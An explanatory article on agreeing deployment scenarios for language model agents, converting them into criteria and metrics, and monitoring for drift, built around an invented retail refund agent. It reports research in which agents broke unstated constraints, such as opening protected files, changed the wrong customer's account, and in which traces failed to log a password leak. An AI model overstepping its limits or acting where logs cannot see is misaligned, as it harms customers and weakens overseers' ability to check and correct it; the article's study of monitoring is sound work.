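# Turning an agreed deployment scenario into evaluation metrics for language model agents, and monitoring the agents for gradual drift

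## What does it mean to hold an agent to an agreed scenario?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works towards a goal by taking actions through software tools. For example, it looks up an order or changes a booking, reads what the tool returns, and uses the result to choose its next action. Companies now use agents to answer customers, write code and do office work that trained staff used to do by following written procedures.

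To hold an agent to an agreed scenario, its stakeholders first have to agree on a deployment scenario, which sets out who will use the agent, for which tasks, with which tools and limits, and when it must pass a case to a person. The stakeholders are everyone who makes decisions about the agent, uses it, is accountable for it or is affected by it. Somebody then has to check that the agent's behaviour fits the scenario, both before release and for as long as the agent runs.

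Researchers have paid far more attention to testing agents than to agreeing what they should do. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found that testing drew the largest share of the work and requirements the smallest. It found little evidence from agents in sustained operation. Practitioners are also unsure how to monitor systems after deployment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran three workshops on monitoring in 2025, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes one participant: "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

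### The agent and its trace

Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with its instructions, tools and memory. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. An evaluator also has no single file of code to inspect, because an agent's "program" is scattered across prompts, tools, memories and policies, as *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) points out.

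The same model can be careful or careless depending on how its search tool is set up, which people may not think of as a safety feature. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations fitted the name, and varied only what the search tool returned. When the tool displayed one reservation and included the second only in a count of matches, 18 older models went ahead in 65% of runs on average. When it listed both, they went ahead in 24%. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study never went ahead in either case, but they did so in at least 93% of runs when the tool returned only the first match and gave no hint of another.

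The main evidence of whether an agent keeps to an agreed scenario is the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results in one run. Many failures are visible only in the trace. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) say that each step of a full trace contains the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned.

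A trace still needs checking against what actually happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, separates the trace from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A trace can also miss violations if it records too few kinds of action. In an example from Barke and Murali, the log covers only reading and sending emails. An agent that leaks a password between the two would satisfy every rule about emails, because the log doesn't record the leak.

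### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A conventional test feeds a program a fixed input and compares the output with a single correct answer. In test-driven development, programmers write such tests before they write the code. *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approach suits programs with stable requirements and repeatable behaviour, and that agents have neither.

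An agent given the same task twice may do two different things, so a single run proves little. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. The 42% figure is closer to what matters for a company whose customers expect the same treatment every time.

An agent may also have several acceptable ways to complete a task. In one benchmark, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem through a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's judgement, served the customer better. The company therefore advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took. This advice is reasonable except when the steps themselves are required. If a rule requires an identity check before anyone accesses an account, issuing a correct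 refund without the check still breaches the rule.

An agent's actions have real effects, and a payment to the wrong person is harder to reverse than a chatbot's wrong sentence, which can be corrected in the next one. Zhao and colleagues added to a simulated retailer a second customer with the same name and postal code as the person making the request. When the look-up tool returned that second customer first, the older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Such a mistake may not produce an error message. Huo and colleagues note that a conventional program often stops at the point of failure, while an agent can carry an early wrong decision through many more steps and finish as if nothing had gone wrong.

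### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online retailer puts an agent in charge of refund requests. The agent can read orders and account data, issue refunds, and hand a conversation to an employee. Support staff want requests resolved quickly, finance wants few wrongful refunds, and compliance wants the agent to check a customer's identity before it uses account data. Customers want a fair hearing and access to a person.

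These wishes are all reasonable, but they conflict. An identity check slows down every conversation. An agent that refuses all doubtful claims will please the finance team but turn away honest customers who have lost a receipt.

The retailer grades 100 conversations a day. At release, 8% of the graded conversations fail.

### From task description to monitoring

Between the four groups' wishes and that 8% lies a chain of steps, set out here with the invented refund agent.

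| Link | What it is | In the invented refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | One stakeholder's own account of what the agent should do | Finance: pay out few wrongful refunds |
| Deployment scenario | The agreed account of users, purpose, tools, limits and handovers | The agent handles refund requests, and a customer can reach a person |
| Specification | The scenario in writing, precise enough to judge behaviour against | Verify the customer before opening an account or order record |
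| Criterion | A statement that one run meets or fails, or meets to a stated degree | In this conversation, the identity check came before the first look-up |
| Metric | A number computed from criterion results over many runs | The share of graded conversations that fail |
| Baseline | The period or data that serves as the standard of comparison | The 8% failure rate at release |
| Monitoring | Repeated measurement after release | 100 graded conversations a day |

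If nobody collects the task descriptions, developers build from whatever documents they find. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems acting as developers do this. It gave them a business's handbooks, support transcripts, spreadsheets and email threads. Some tasks also included a simulated client who knew requirements that appeared in none of the records. The developers had to build a customer-service agent, which was then tested with simulated customers. The best AI developer's agents passed 23.9% of the trials, compared with 82.2% for a reference written by experts. The developers searched the records by keyword instead of reading them, and they asked the client almost nothing, though a single question would have revealed some of the missing requirements. They also checked their work with tests they wrote themselves, which contained the same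 misunderstandings as the agents. Some of the gap has other causes, since the developers also managed their budgets badly and settled for the first design that ran.

Unless a scenario is written down precisely, each reader has to decide how the agent should handle the difficult cases. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same initial specification and reach different answers. Compliance's wish in the refund case shows how precise a short sentence may need to be. An agent that opens the account before checking identity still satisfies "The agent checks identity." Adding "first" rules that out, but still allows the agent to check Maria Gonzalez and then open the account of another Maria Gonzalez. Barke and Murali close both gaps by requiring that authentication of the corresponding customer precede order retrieval, a rule that a program can test against a trace.

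Other wishes are harder to handle this way. "A fair hearing" is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. The retailer therefore needs indicators, observable things that it takes as evidence of fairness, such as whether the agent asked for the customer's account of events before refusing. These can be graded by people or by a model judge, a second language model that scores the first one's traces and makes mistakes of its own. Either way, the criterion has to be clear enough for graders to agree. Anthropic's test for a good task is that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on whether the agent passed. Where they would not, their disagreement adds noise to the metric.

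A single failure rate can also hide changes in the kinds of failure it counts. Suppose a refund agent grants fewer wrongful refunds but refuses correspondingly more honest customers. Its failure rate stays at 8%, even though the company is better off and honest customers are worse off. Kaplan (2026) found this effect in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, after training two small models further on subtly harmful advice and testing several kinds of misbehaviour separately. The damage was concentrated in particular kinds, and a single overall score would have missed it.

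A metric needs a baseline for comparison, and the baseline needs a margin of error because an unchanged agent's score varies from day to day. Kaplan recommends a null test, which measures the same model twice to see how much the results differ. If the refund agent has a true failure rate of 8% and 100 conversations are graded each day, the expected count is 8 failures a day with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 2.7. If conversations fail independently, the count will be between 3 and 13 on about 96% of days. If the true rate rose to 10%, a typical day would have 10 failures, which is well within the normal range for an 8% rate.

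A baseline also becomes outdated when the underlying model changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for supervising agents inside organisations, requires a company to suspend an agent when the provider releases a new version of the model, and to build a new baseline before reinstating it. Comparing the updated agent with the old baseline could produce false alarms or, worse, false reassurance. Suspension seems excessive for an agent that handles a shop's refunds, but the reasoning about baselines applies to deployments of any size.

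The last link is monitoring, which Rao and colleagues define broadly as any type of measurement once a system is at least partly in operation. Without monitoring, a team learns of a decline from complaints. Anthropic describes teams whose users report that the agent "feels worse" after a change, and who can only verify this by guessing and checking. Monitoring can also produce false alarms, which are alerts when nothing has changed, and it involves a detection delay, which is the time or number of observations between a change and the alert.

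### Drift, step changes and what can change

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour away from what the stakeholders accepted at release. A sudden change is a step change, though the literature often uses "drift" for both. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), which covers models that make predictions from changing data, counts a sudden break as one type of drift. The slower types it describes also apply fairly well to agents. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate, and the new one becomes more common. For example, the hypothetical refund agent might skip the identity check in one conversation in a hundred, and later in one in fifty. In incremental drift, the pattern itself moves through intermediate stages, as when the agent becomes slightly more generous each week. A pattern can also recur, for instance every January when customers return their presents.

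The retailer can date a step change and look up what happened that day, but drift has no single date to investigate. If the retailer compares each week only with the week before, it may never notice drift, because the baseline changes along with the agent. Several small step changes in the same direction also look like drift over a long period.

An agent can also change within one long session, even while the model and its set-up stay fixed, because the conversation so far influences what it does next. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real programming sessions at various points and put the same unrelated questions to each copy, leaving the original session undisturbed. In a fresh chat, a model might deny having preferences, but after hours of programming work it might name Python as its favourite language. The shift often appeared by the earliest point they measured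 and then persisted, whereas the word "drift" suggests gradual change. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that the context an agent accumulates can also weaken its adherence to its goal.

Change across weeks of deployment is different from change within a conversation. Each refund conversation normally starts afresh, so problems in one don't carry over to the next unless the agent stores something in memory. But an effect within conversations can look like change over months. If customers' conversations grow longer over the autumn and long conversations go worse, the monthly failure rate will rise even though the agent behaves at every point in a conversation just as it did in the summer. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines agent drift as progressive degradation over extended interactions and models periods of 3 to 18 months. Its results come entirely from simulation, so they provide terms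 for describing drift but no rates for real deployments.

Several things can change the refund agent's 8%. The provider may change the model while the retailer's software keeps reaching it at the same address. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software libraries, where updates carry version numbers and developers choose when to adopt them. Someone at the retailer may edit the instructions. A tool may start returning search results in a different order. The agent's memory may fill with notes from old cases. Xia and colleagues write that agents continuously learn from use, but for many agents this is true only of their memory, because the model stays the same until somebody retrains or replaces it. The incoming requests may change too. For example, a batch of faulty kettles brings harder disputes, and the same agent fails more of them.

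The score can also change while the agent and its customers stay the same. If the judge is a language model, its provider may update it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that found a strong effect in May, but when it was repeated in June with the same procedure and the same named version of the evaluating model, the effect was absent from all eight runs. The paper attributes this to a silent update. Human graders' standards shift too. After a costly fraud, the retailer's graders may start to fail conversations they would have passed at release, which raises the failure rate even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

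## How are differing descriptions of the task brought to light?

Before anyone can grade the refund agent's conversations, somebody has to find out what each group at the retailer thinks the agent is for. The groups' different goals explain some of the disagreement, but people with the same goal can also describe the agent differently.

People describe the same task differently partly because they see different parts of the work. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIRCLE*, a framework for evaluating AI in use, that people in different roles experience the same setting differently. Support staff see the refund conversation, finance sees a payment at the end of the month, and compliance may see nothing until a customer complains.

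Another reason is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have never written down. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives an illustrative case. An employee asks a company's HR chatbot whether parental leave covers adoption. The policy doesn't say, so an HR partner answers by email. Three weeks later another employee asks the same question, and the chatbot still has no answer. If someone had asked the HR partner to describe the chatbot's task, adoption would probably not have come up.

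People also leave out rules that seem too obvious to state. Managers rarely tell support staff not to browse a customer's old complaints out of curiosity, but an agent with access to the complaints may open them if they look useful.

Even together, the stakeholders can be wrong about the users. *Toward Best Practices for Explainable B2B Machine Learning* (2019), written by builders of recruitment chatbots, warns that a chatbot in use may reveal needs that nobody anticipated. Almost half of the job seekers' traffic to their chatbots came outside working hours, which matters if the plan is to hand difficult cases to an employee.

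### What agents do with incomplete instructions

Whatever the stakeholders fail to mention will probably be missing from the agent's instructions too. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how agents handle such gaps. They prepared seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting directory permissions. One version gave the goal, the context (which files, people and sources to use) and the constraints (what the agent may not do). The other six each made one of these three ambiguous or left it out.

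Five models each attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, which are the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its tool calls. That made 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A run counted as successful if it was both complete and compliant. It was complete if it produced the required result through the required steps, and compliant if it broke none of the constraints in the full version, including any that the agent had never received.

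| Instructions | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
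| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the instructions left out the goal, most agents failed to finish but broke few rules, and whoever had asked for the work would notice the failure. Agents that weren't given the constraints finished as often as those with full instructions, but every finished run had broken a rule, and anyone who checked only the result would have thought the job was done well.

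The benchmark tempts agents to break unstated rules, so its 4.7% compliance rate does not estimate how often they respect such rules at work. In the full version of the meeting task, the agent is forbidden to open certain protected files, and the tools that open them carry a warning. The version without constraints removes both the ban and the warning, and includes an instruction to use any validation material that appears useful. An agent that then opens the files is hardly reckless. Still, the result shows how little agents can be relied on to work out a missing rule themselves.

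The agents also did not often ask for clarification, doing so in about a third of runs with a missing goal but only one in twenty with missing constraints. The difference is understandable, since an agent can tell that it lacks a goal but may have no reason to suspect that it lacks a rule. Zhao and colleagues' newest models had the same difficulty when a search tool gave no hint of a second matching record.

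Nobody answered the agents' questions in the experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They gave each run in which an agent asked a question the same system's average score under full instructions. By this estimate, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints are missing. Even these figures are generous, because the estimate assumes that one answer would restore everything the agent lacked and ignores rules the agent had broken before asking.

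Whether an agent asks also depends heavily on its harness. With incomplete instructions, DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in one harness and 3.0% in another. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions, but came fourth and fifth out of five when the instructions were incomplete. Newer models may do better, but a company would be unwise to rely on the agent to discover what its stakeholders forgot to say.

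### Context specification

Guides for developers offer limited help with collecting requirements. Ge and colleagues examined guidance from Anthropic, Microsoft and the software company LangChain, and found that it starts from a chosen use case and does not specify how to turn the task's goals into stakeholder requirements. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a more systematic procedure, context specification, which turns stakeholders' scattered concerns into named constructs that an evaluator can look for. Context specification is the first of the six stages in CIRCLE, which ends with continuous monitoring.

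The paper's example is a publicly owned railway operator with 1,000 employees that wants to use AI in hiring operations controllers across 20 regions. The system ranks applicants, and HR staff can ask a chatbot about them. The case is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real deployments to future work. Nobody yet knows how well the procedure works when time, staff and money are short.

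The team begins by listing the procedure's inputs, which are the people involved and their roles, the system's purpose and likely uses, the constraints and customs of the workplace, and any relevant documents, logs and regulations. The people should include those who decide on the system, those who will use it or be accountable for it, and those who stand to gain or lose from the choice of evaluation criteria. At the railway, the inputs include an organisation chart, the vendor's documents and the emails that explain why management wanted an evaluation.

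The next step is elicitation, which means getting people to say what matters to them and how the work is actually done. The railway's team interviews HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, maps the steps of the hiring process, and watches selected HR staff try out a mock-up. A language model can search the policies and suggest topics, but Holmes and colleagues don't see it as a substitute for talking to people, because time pressure and informal workarounds seldom appear in documents.

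In the third step, systematization, the team groups and filters the concerns it has heard, and names and defines each one. A worry that employees will depend on the tool and lose their skills becomes the construct "over-reliance". Whether the tool creates rework or saves time becomes "productivity", and whether it shifts liability to frontline workers becomes "accountability".

This step can also hide a disagreement. If finance and customers both ask for "fair" refunds, a hurried team may record both requests as fairness, even though finance wants the same rule for everyone and customers want their circumstances considered. The paper calls for definitions precise enough that different people understand them in compatible ways, which should expose the disagreement, but it offers no procedure for resolving one.

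The team then makes a first attempt at operationalization, which means connecting each construct to something observable. It does this by describing a linking mechanism, a plausible path from the system's behaviour to an outcome. At the railway, screeners who are short of time may accept the top-ranked candidates by default, giving the ranking more influence than anyone intended. An evaluator could count how often screeners override the ranking and note whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application. Tests run entirely on a computer would not reveal this effect, because it depends on how people behave under pressure.

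All of this goes into a Context Brief, which records the stakeholders, decision points, constraints, suspected mechanisms, and remaining uncertainties. The brief also maps each priority item to a construct and each construct to candidate indicators. The paper doesn't print a complete row of this mapping, but one can be assembled from its parts. The worry about lost skills maps to the construct of over-reliance, which maps to the frequency of overrides as an indicator. These indicators need further work before they can serve as criteria.

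In the railway example, the paper counts job candidates among the affected groups but describes no interviews with them, and the sample brief doesn't list them as stakeholders. A real company in a hurry could easily make the same omission. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge other obstacles, including out-of-date documents and a lack of staff who know how to run this kind of exercise.

### Getting people to say what they would leave out

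Interviews work well for uncovering goals and worries, which people can usually put into words, but less well for habits. A process map helps with habits because the interviewer can point to each step and ask who does it, what they look at, and what happens when something is missing.

Software can conduct some of the interviews, though the evidence for this is thin. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes an interviewing agent that its developers tested mainly against simulated users. Six students with software engineering backgrounds also tried it and rated it above the alternatives, but they worked from a prepared scenario about a salon, so they had no years of unwritten practice for an interviewer to uncover.

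People often say more about what they want from an agent when shown a concrete case than when asked a general question. Someone who has agreed that the agent should "follow the policy" may object to a trace in which it does exactly that. The cases should include awkward ones, because easy ones, such as refunding an undamaged parcel returned the next day, are unlikely to reveal disagreement.

In *Addressing trust requirements in the design of an open-source … chatbot*, Axetorn, Edholm and colleagues (2026) show what questioning people separately and using concrete cases can each reveal. They built an HR chatbot at a large multinational company. They began by interviewing six employees for about an hour each and holding a two-day workshop with five of the company's AI experts.

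Both groups cared most about reliability, and the experts preferred no answer to a wrong one. Asking the groups separately exposed a difference over security. Employees worried that the chatbot might reveal personal data or break legal rules. The experts agreed that HR data was sensitive, but considered guardrails (filters on the model's inputs and outputs) unnecessary in early development because security requirements vary so much between organisations. The study does not treat this as a conflict. The prototype left out security measures, and in the second round the researchers asked employees to assume security was adequate when judging its reliability, so nobody had to resolve the difference.

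For that second round, five of the six employees returned and saw the prototype's answers beside the correct ones. One pointed out that HR staff sometimes grant exceptions, such as for relatives the policy doesn't list, so a chatbot that sticks to the policy might seem biased by comparison. The employees also disagreed about how the chatbot should answer broad questions. Some would accept an incomplete answer if the chatbot labelled it as incomplete, while others thought leaving out important information would undermine trust.

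Neither point appears in the reported findings of the first round. The demonstration may have prompted them, but a second conversation on the same subject may have done so too, and the study had no comparison group. It also covered only one company, and the participants were technically confident staff whom a supervisor had helped select.

A metric can even hide a difference in how people describe the task. Several employees liked answers that cited their sources, but including a citation sometimes lowered an answer's automated relevance score. If the retailer had adopted such a score without asking its customers, it would have judged answers by someone else's standard.

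Axetorn and colleagues questioned the employees individually before taking the results to the experts. A company can go further and have each party write its own task description before any meeting. In a meeting, the first or most senior speaker tends to frame the discussion, and others may drop a point that seems out of place. Separate documents preserve those points and show where one group wrote a paragraph and another wrote nothing. The method takes little effort, but people can't write down what they don't realise they know, so the company also needs to use concrete cases.

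### Four descriptions of the refund agent

In the invented refund case, the retailer asks support, finance and compliance each to write a short description of the task. Customers have no department to write one, so a researcher interviews a dozen people who recently asked for refunds and summarises what they want.

- Support staff: Settle the request in one conversation. If the order history fits the customer's story, pay at once. Call one of us only when you are stuck.
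- Finance: Pay only within 30 days of delivery and against a receipt. Send anything over £100 to an employee.
- Compliance: Check who the customer is before opening an account or order record. Record the reason for every decision.
- Customers: Ask what happened before you decide. Explain a refusal. Let us speak to a person when we ask.

Laid side by side, they differ on at least four questions. A dash means that the description is silent.

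| Question | Support | Finance | Compliance | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What proof does a claim need? | An order history that fits | A receipt | – | Their own account should count |
| When does an employee take over? | When the agent is stuck | Above £100 | – | Whenever the customer asks |
| When may the agent open the order? | Straight away | – | After the identity check | – |
| What must accompany a refusal? | – | – | A recorded reason | An explanation to the customer |

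A dash may mean that a group has no view, or that it thought the answer was too obvious to state. To find out which, the researcher shows all four groups the same case, in which someone who has been a customer for six years asks for a refund on a £40 kettle 33 days after delivery and has thrown away the receipt.

Finance would refuse the refund. Support says it would pay because staff have always given regular customers an extra week. Finance has never heard of this practice because its records show the amount and date of each refund but not the delivery date. Compliance asks how the agent could know this was a regular customer before checking the customer's identity. Two of the customers say they would have given up as soon as the agent mentioned a receipt.

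The extra week is added to the list as a fifth difference. The retailer now has to decide, by negotiation or some kind of vote, which version of each rule the agent will follow.

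## How are conflicting descriptions settled, and is the agreement real?

The four groups in the invented refund case differ on five questions, but not every difference is a conflict. Compliance wants a recorded reason for each refusal, customers want an explanation, and the agent can give both. Boehm and Egyed (1998), in *Software requirements negotiation*, studied real teams planning library archive systems and found that most of what stakeholders asked for was uncontroversial. Once the retailer has set aside the differences that don't conflict, it can spend its time on questions where one group's gain is another's loss, such as the extra week that support staff give regular customers.

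### Negotiating over interests

WinWin is the best-known method for negotiating software requirements. Boehm, Bose and colleagues (1994), in *Software requirements as negotiated win conditions*, objected that existing methods served developers, users and customers but often neglected others, such as maintainers, testers and sometimes the public. Most later techniques are variations on WinWin, according to *A Systematic Mapping of Software Requirements Negotiation Techniques*.

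*WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems* (Boehm, 2000) describes a negotiation in which each stakeholder enters "win conditions", the things they need from the system. If everyone accepts a win condition, it becomes an agreement. If someone objects, the parties record the conflict as an issue and propose options that might resolve it. An option becomes an agreement once everyone accepts it. The negotiation ends when agreements cover every win condition and no issue is open.

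In the refund case, finance demands a receipt because it wants proof that the customer bought the item from the shop. The order record also proves this, and compliance already wants an identity check before the agent opens that record. The groups can therefore agree that the agent checks identity first and then uses the order record instead of a receipt. The extra week is harder to agree on because every late refund costs money. One option is to allow it only for regular customers and refunds up to £100.

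WinWin gives little help in choosing between options. *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference* calls that step ad hoc. Agreements may also break down after the meeting. Boehm managed a $100 million US defence research programme through monthly meetings, each of which ended in an agreement that seemed like progress. By the next meeting most of that progress had been lost, because each stakeholder had "reinterpreted" the agreement alone. In a later project, librarians wanted to redo all the negotiations once they saw a prototype.

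Boehm argues that a deal that leaves one party worse off usually ends badly for the winners too. A cheap, sloppy product pleases the developer and the buyer until users reject it and somebody has to pay for a new one. The argument is weaker when the losers can't make the winners notice the loss. If the agent refuses a customer's honest claim, the customer may shop elsewhere, and finance may never connect the lost sales with its rule.

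### Ranked goals and hard limits

When the parties can't satisfy every wish, they can rank their goals, so that the higher one prevails in a conflict, or set hard limits that no benefit may override. The identity check is a good candidate for a hard limit because a single breach can expose a stranger's account, and an auditor can easily spot a breach in a trace.

Strict rankings ignore how much a lower priority suffers to protect a higher one. If preventing wrongful refunds always came first, the agent would turn away any number of honest customers to avoid one doubtful payment. Hard limits can also conflict. Suppose the agent must never open an order before the customer passes an identity check, and must never refuse a claim without looking at the order. If a customer fails the check, the agent has no permitted response unless the specification also lets it hand the case to an employee.

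Carefully written documents contain such conflicts too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. Under this specification, a model should assume the user has good intentions and also restrict potentially harmful information. For some requests, a model breaches the second principle if it answers and the first if it refuses.

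### Decision rights, votes and scores

Decision rights determine who decides when talks fail. In negotiated rulemaking, a US government agency brings the affected parties together to negotiate a regulation before adopting it. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) cites research that found full consensus in roughly a third of these proceedings. An authority with the final say can end a deadlock, and everyone knows who is answerable for the result. But a party that expects the authority to take its side has little reason to concede, and the authority may know less about the work than the people it overrules. For example, the retailer's finance director could abolish the extra week without learning why support staff introduced it.

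Voting is quick, but it ignores how much each voter has at stake and leaves out customers unless someone gives them a vote. The result can also depend on the order of the votes. Suppose the three departments vote on what the agent should do with a late claim. Support prefers paying, then refusing, then handing the case over. Finance prefers refusing, then handing over, then paying. Compliance prefers handing over, then paying, then refusing. Paying beats refusing, refusing beats handing over, and handing over beats paying, each by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

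Scoring takes into account how strongly each group feels. *Quantitative WinWin* (2002) adds quantitative methods to Boehm's approach for this kind of decision. In a simple version, each group scores every option, someone assigns each group a weight, and the option with the highest weighted total wins. Here are invented scores out of ten for the extra week.

| Option | Support | Finance | Compliance | Customers | Equal weights | Finance 10% | Finance 60% |
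|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to 30 days | 2 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 4.75 | 3.9 | **6.7** |
| Extra week for regular customers, up to £100 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 | **6.75** | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| No time limit if the order history fits | 9 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6.25 | **7.1** | 4.3 |

In the last two columns the other three groups share the remaining weight equally. Each option wins under one set of weights, so the choice of weights decides the outcome. Groups also have an incentive to exaggerate their scores, and someone may overrule the scores afterwards. Ge and colleagues describe a test of form-filling assistants whose designers collected people's judgements about what information a form needs, then let general norms override those judgements.

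### Structured deliberation

Deliberation can change what people want, or produce an option nobody had scored. Boehm describes an exercise for deadlocked groups called Point-Counterpoint. Each participant types their strongest argument, swaps pages, and writes the best counterargument to what is on the new page, even if they agree with it. They then swap again and write an argument that bridges the two positions. At the retailer, someone from finance might end up arguing for the customer of six years with the kettle.

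The results depend heavily on how the exercise is run. Boehm reports that teams with the same software and task differed dramatically in productivity because of the instructions they received at the start. Deliberation also has no natural end, so the retailer would still need to give someone the final decision, or hold a vote, on whatever remains unresolved.

### Letting language models negotiate

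Two systems published in March and April 2026 use language models to negotiate. In *QUARE* (2026), Cheng, Kim and colleagues gave one model, GPT-4o mini, five roles: safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness and responsibility. Each role writes requirements from the same short project description. The system then finds pairs of requirements with similar wording, and a model classifies each pair as redundant, competing for a limited resource or logically incompatible. The roles propose, criticise and revise for at most three rounds, and the system settles any remaining conflicts using weighted priorities.

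In one example, the safety role allowed a self-driving car 500 milliseconds to combine its sensor readings, while the efficiency role required 30. The third round produced a design that satisfied both, which is the kind of outcome human teams seek in WinWin negotiation. A fast check finishes within 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases. When something looks abnormal, a slower check of up to 500 milliseconds runs in the background while the car keeps planning with the fast result.

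Across five test systems (the car, a cash machine, a library, a roll-call system and a bookkeeping system), QUARE resolved 25.0% of the conflicts it detected, compared with 66.7% for an earlier system called MARE. Cheng and colleagues point out that QUARE detected 3.2 times as many. By these figures, for every 100 conflicts MARE found, it resolved 67, while QUARE found 320 and resolved 80. Finding more conflicts is useful, but QUARE left three quarters of them to the priority weights instead of settling them by argument.

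QUARE's headline results provide little evidence about negotiation. Its requirements covered 98.2% of the applicable clauses in industry standards, compared with 47.6% for MARE, but MARE had no step for looking up those clauses. The negotiation preserved 100% of the requirements' meaning, as expected, because that stage records its conclusions without rewriting the text. A model judge rated QUARE 1.24 points higher than MARE for feasibility on a five-point scale, while two human raters rated it 0.03 points higher on a sample of 74 requirements.

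*ArgRE* (2026), by Cheng, Kim and colleagues, uses the same roles and test systems but settles conflicts by formal argumentation. Every proposal, criticism and revision counts as an argument, and some arguments attack others. The program accepts each argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. A reader can trace the steps to see why a requirement was kept.

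In the self-driving example, the rule formally accepts both the final design and the original 500-millisecond proposal, even though both roles had moved on from the original. This happens because every argument that attacked the original has itself been defeated. A later step merges the two and keeps the old proposal only as history.

Three raters scored how well ArgRE justified 21 requirements and gave it 4.32 out of 5, against 3.07 for a version without formal argumentation. The comparison favours ArgRE because the raters saw only the final requirements from the other version, without the reasoning. The raters agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Coverage of industry standards fell from 98.2% to 84.7% because the stricter rule drops some requirements.

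When two requirements conflict, ArgRE's cautious setting accepts neither and leaves the choice to a person. A more permissive setting uses priority weights to pick one. For a retailer, the cautious setting seems better because it shows people where they still have to decide.

### Agreement among simulated stakeholders

Neither system was tested on a dispute between real stakeholders, and the ArgRE paper states that it does not evaluate whether its negotiations represent real conflicts. Five roles played by one model may also share assumptions that five departments would not share.

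Small changes in the set-up can determine whether simulated parties agree at all. Andric had agents bargain over financial and electricity regulations for up to 15 turns, with an authority deciding whatever remained open. Agents that kept no notes reached agreement in 1 of 315 runs. When the two models in the main experiment wrote themselves short notes on concessions and open issues, they agreed in 84 of 90 runs. Neither rate is close to the one-third agreement rate in real rulemaking. Giving agents the same notes ready-made had no effect, so even a careful designer might not predict which result a simulation would give.

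Basing the agents on particular people doesn't solve the problem. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with one participant's pre-discussion answer. The agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. On a version of the puzzle whose answer the models could not have memorised, the reasoning groups agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. The agents almost always posted, whereas about a fifth of the people never did, and in a real meeting the quiet person may be the one with an objection.

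Agents often settle too early. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 2,677 traces in which a group of agents reached its decision in a flawed way. In 1,913 of them, the agents converged before anyone had checked the answer, and in 153, they appeared to agree but had left a conflict unresolved.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. Legal experts reconstructed the mediation of 20 real disputes and compared the results with simulated versions. They could not distinguish the two on most of 18 criteria. Models can evidently write a convincing mediation, but that does not establish that the actual parties would have accepted its terms.

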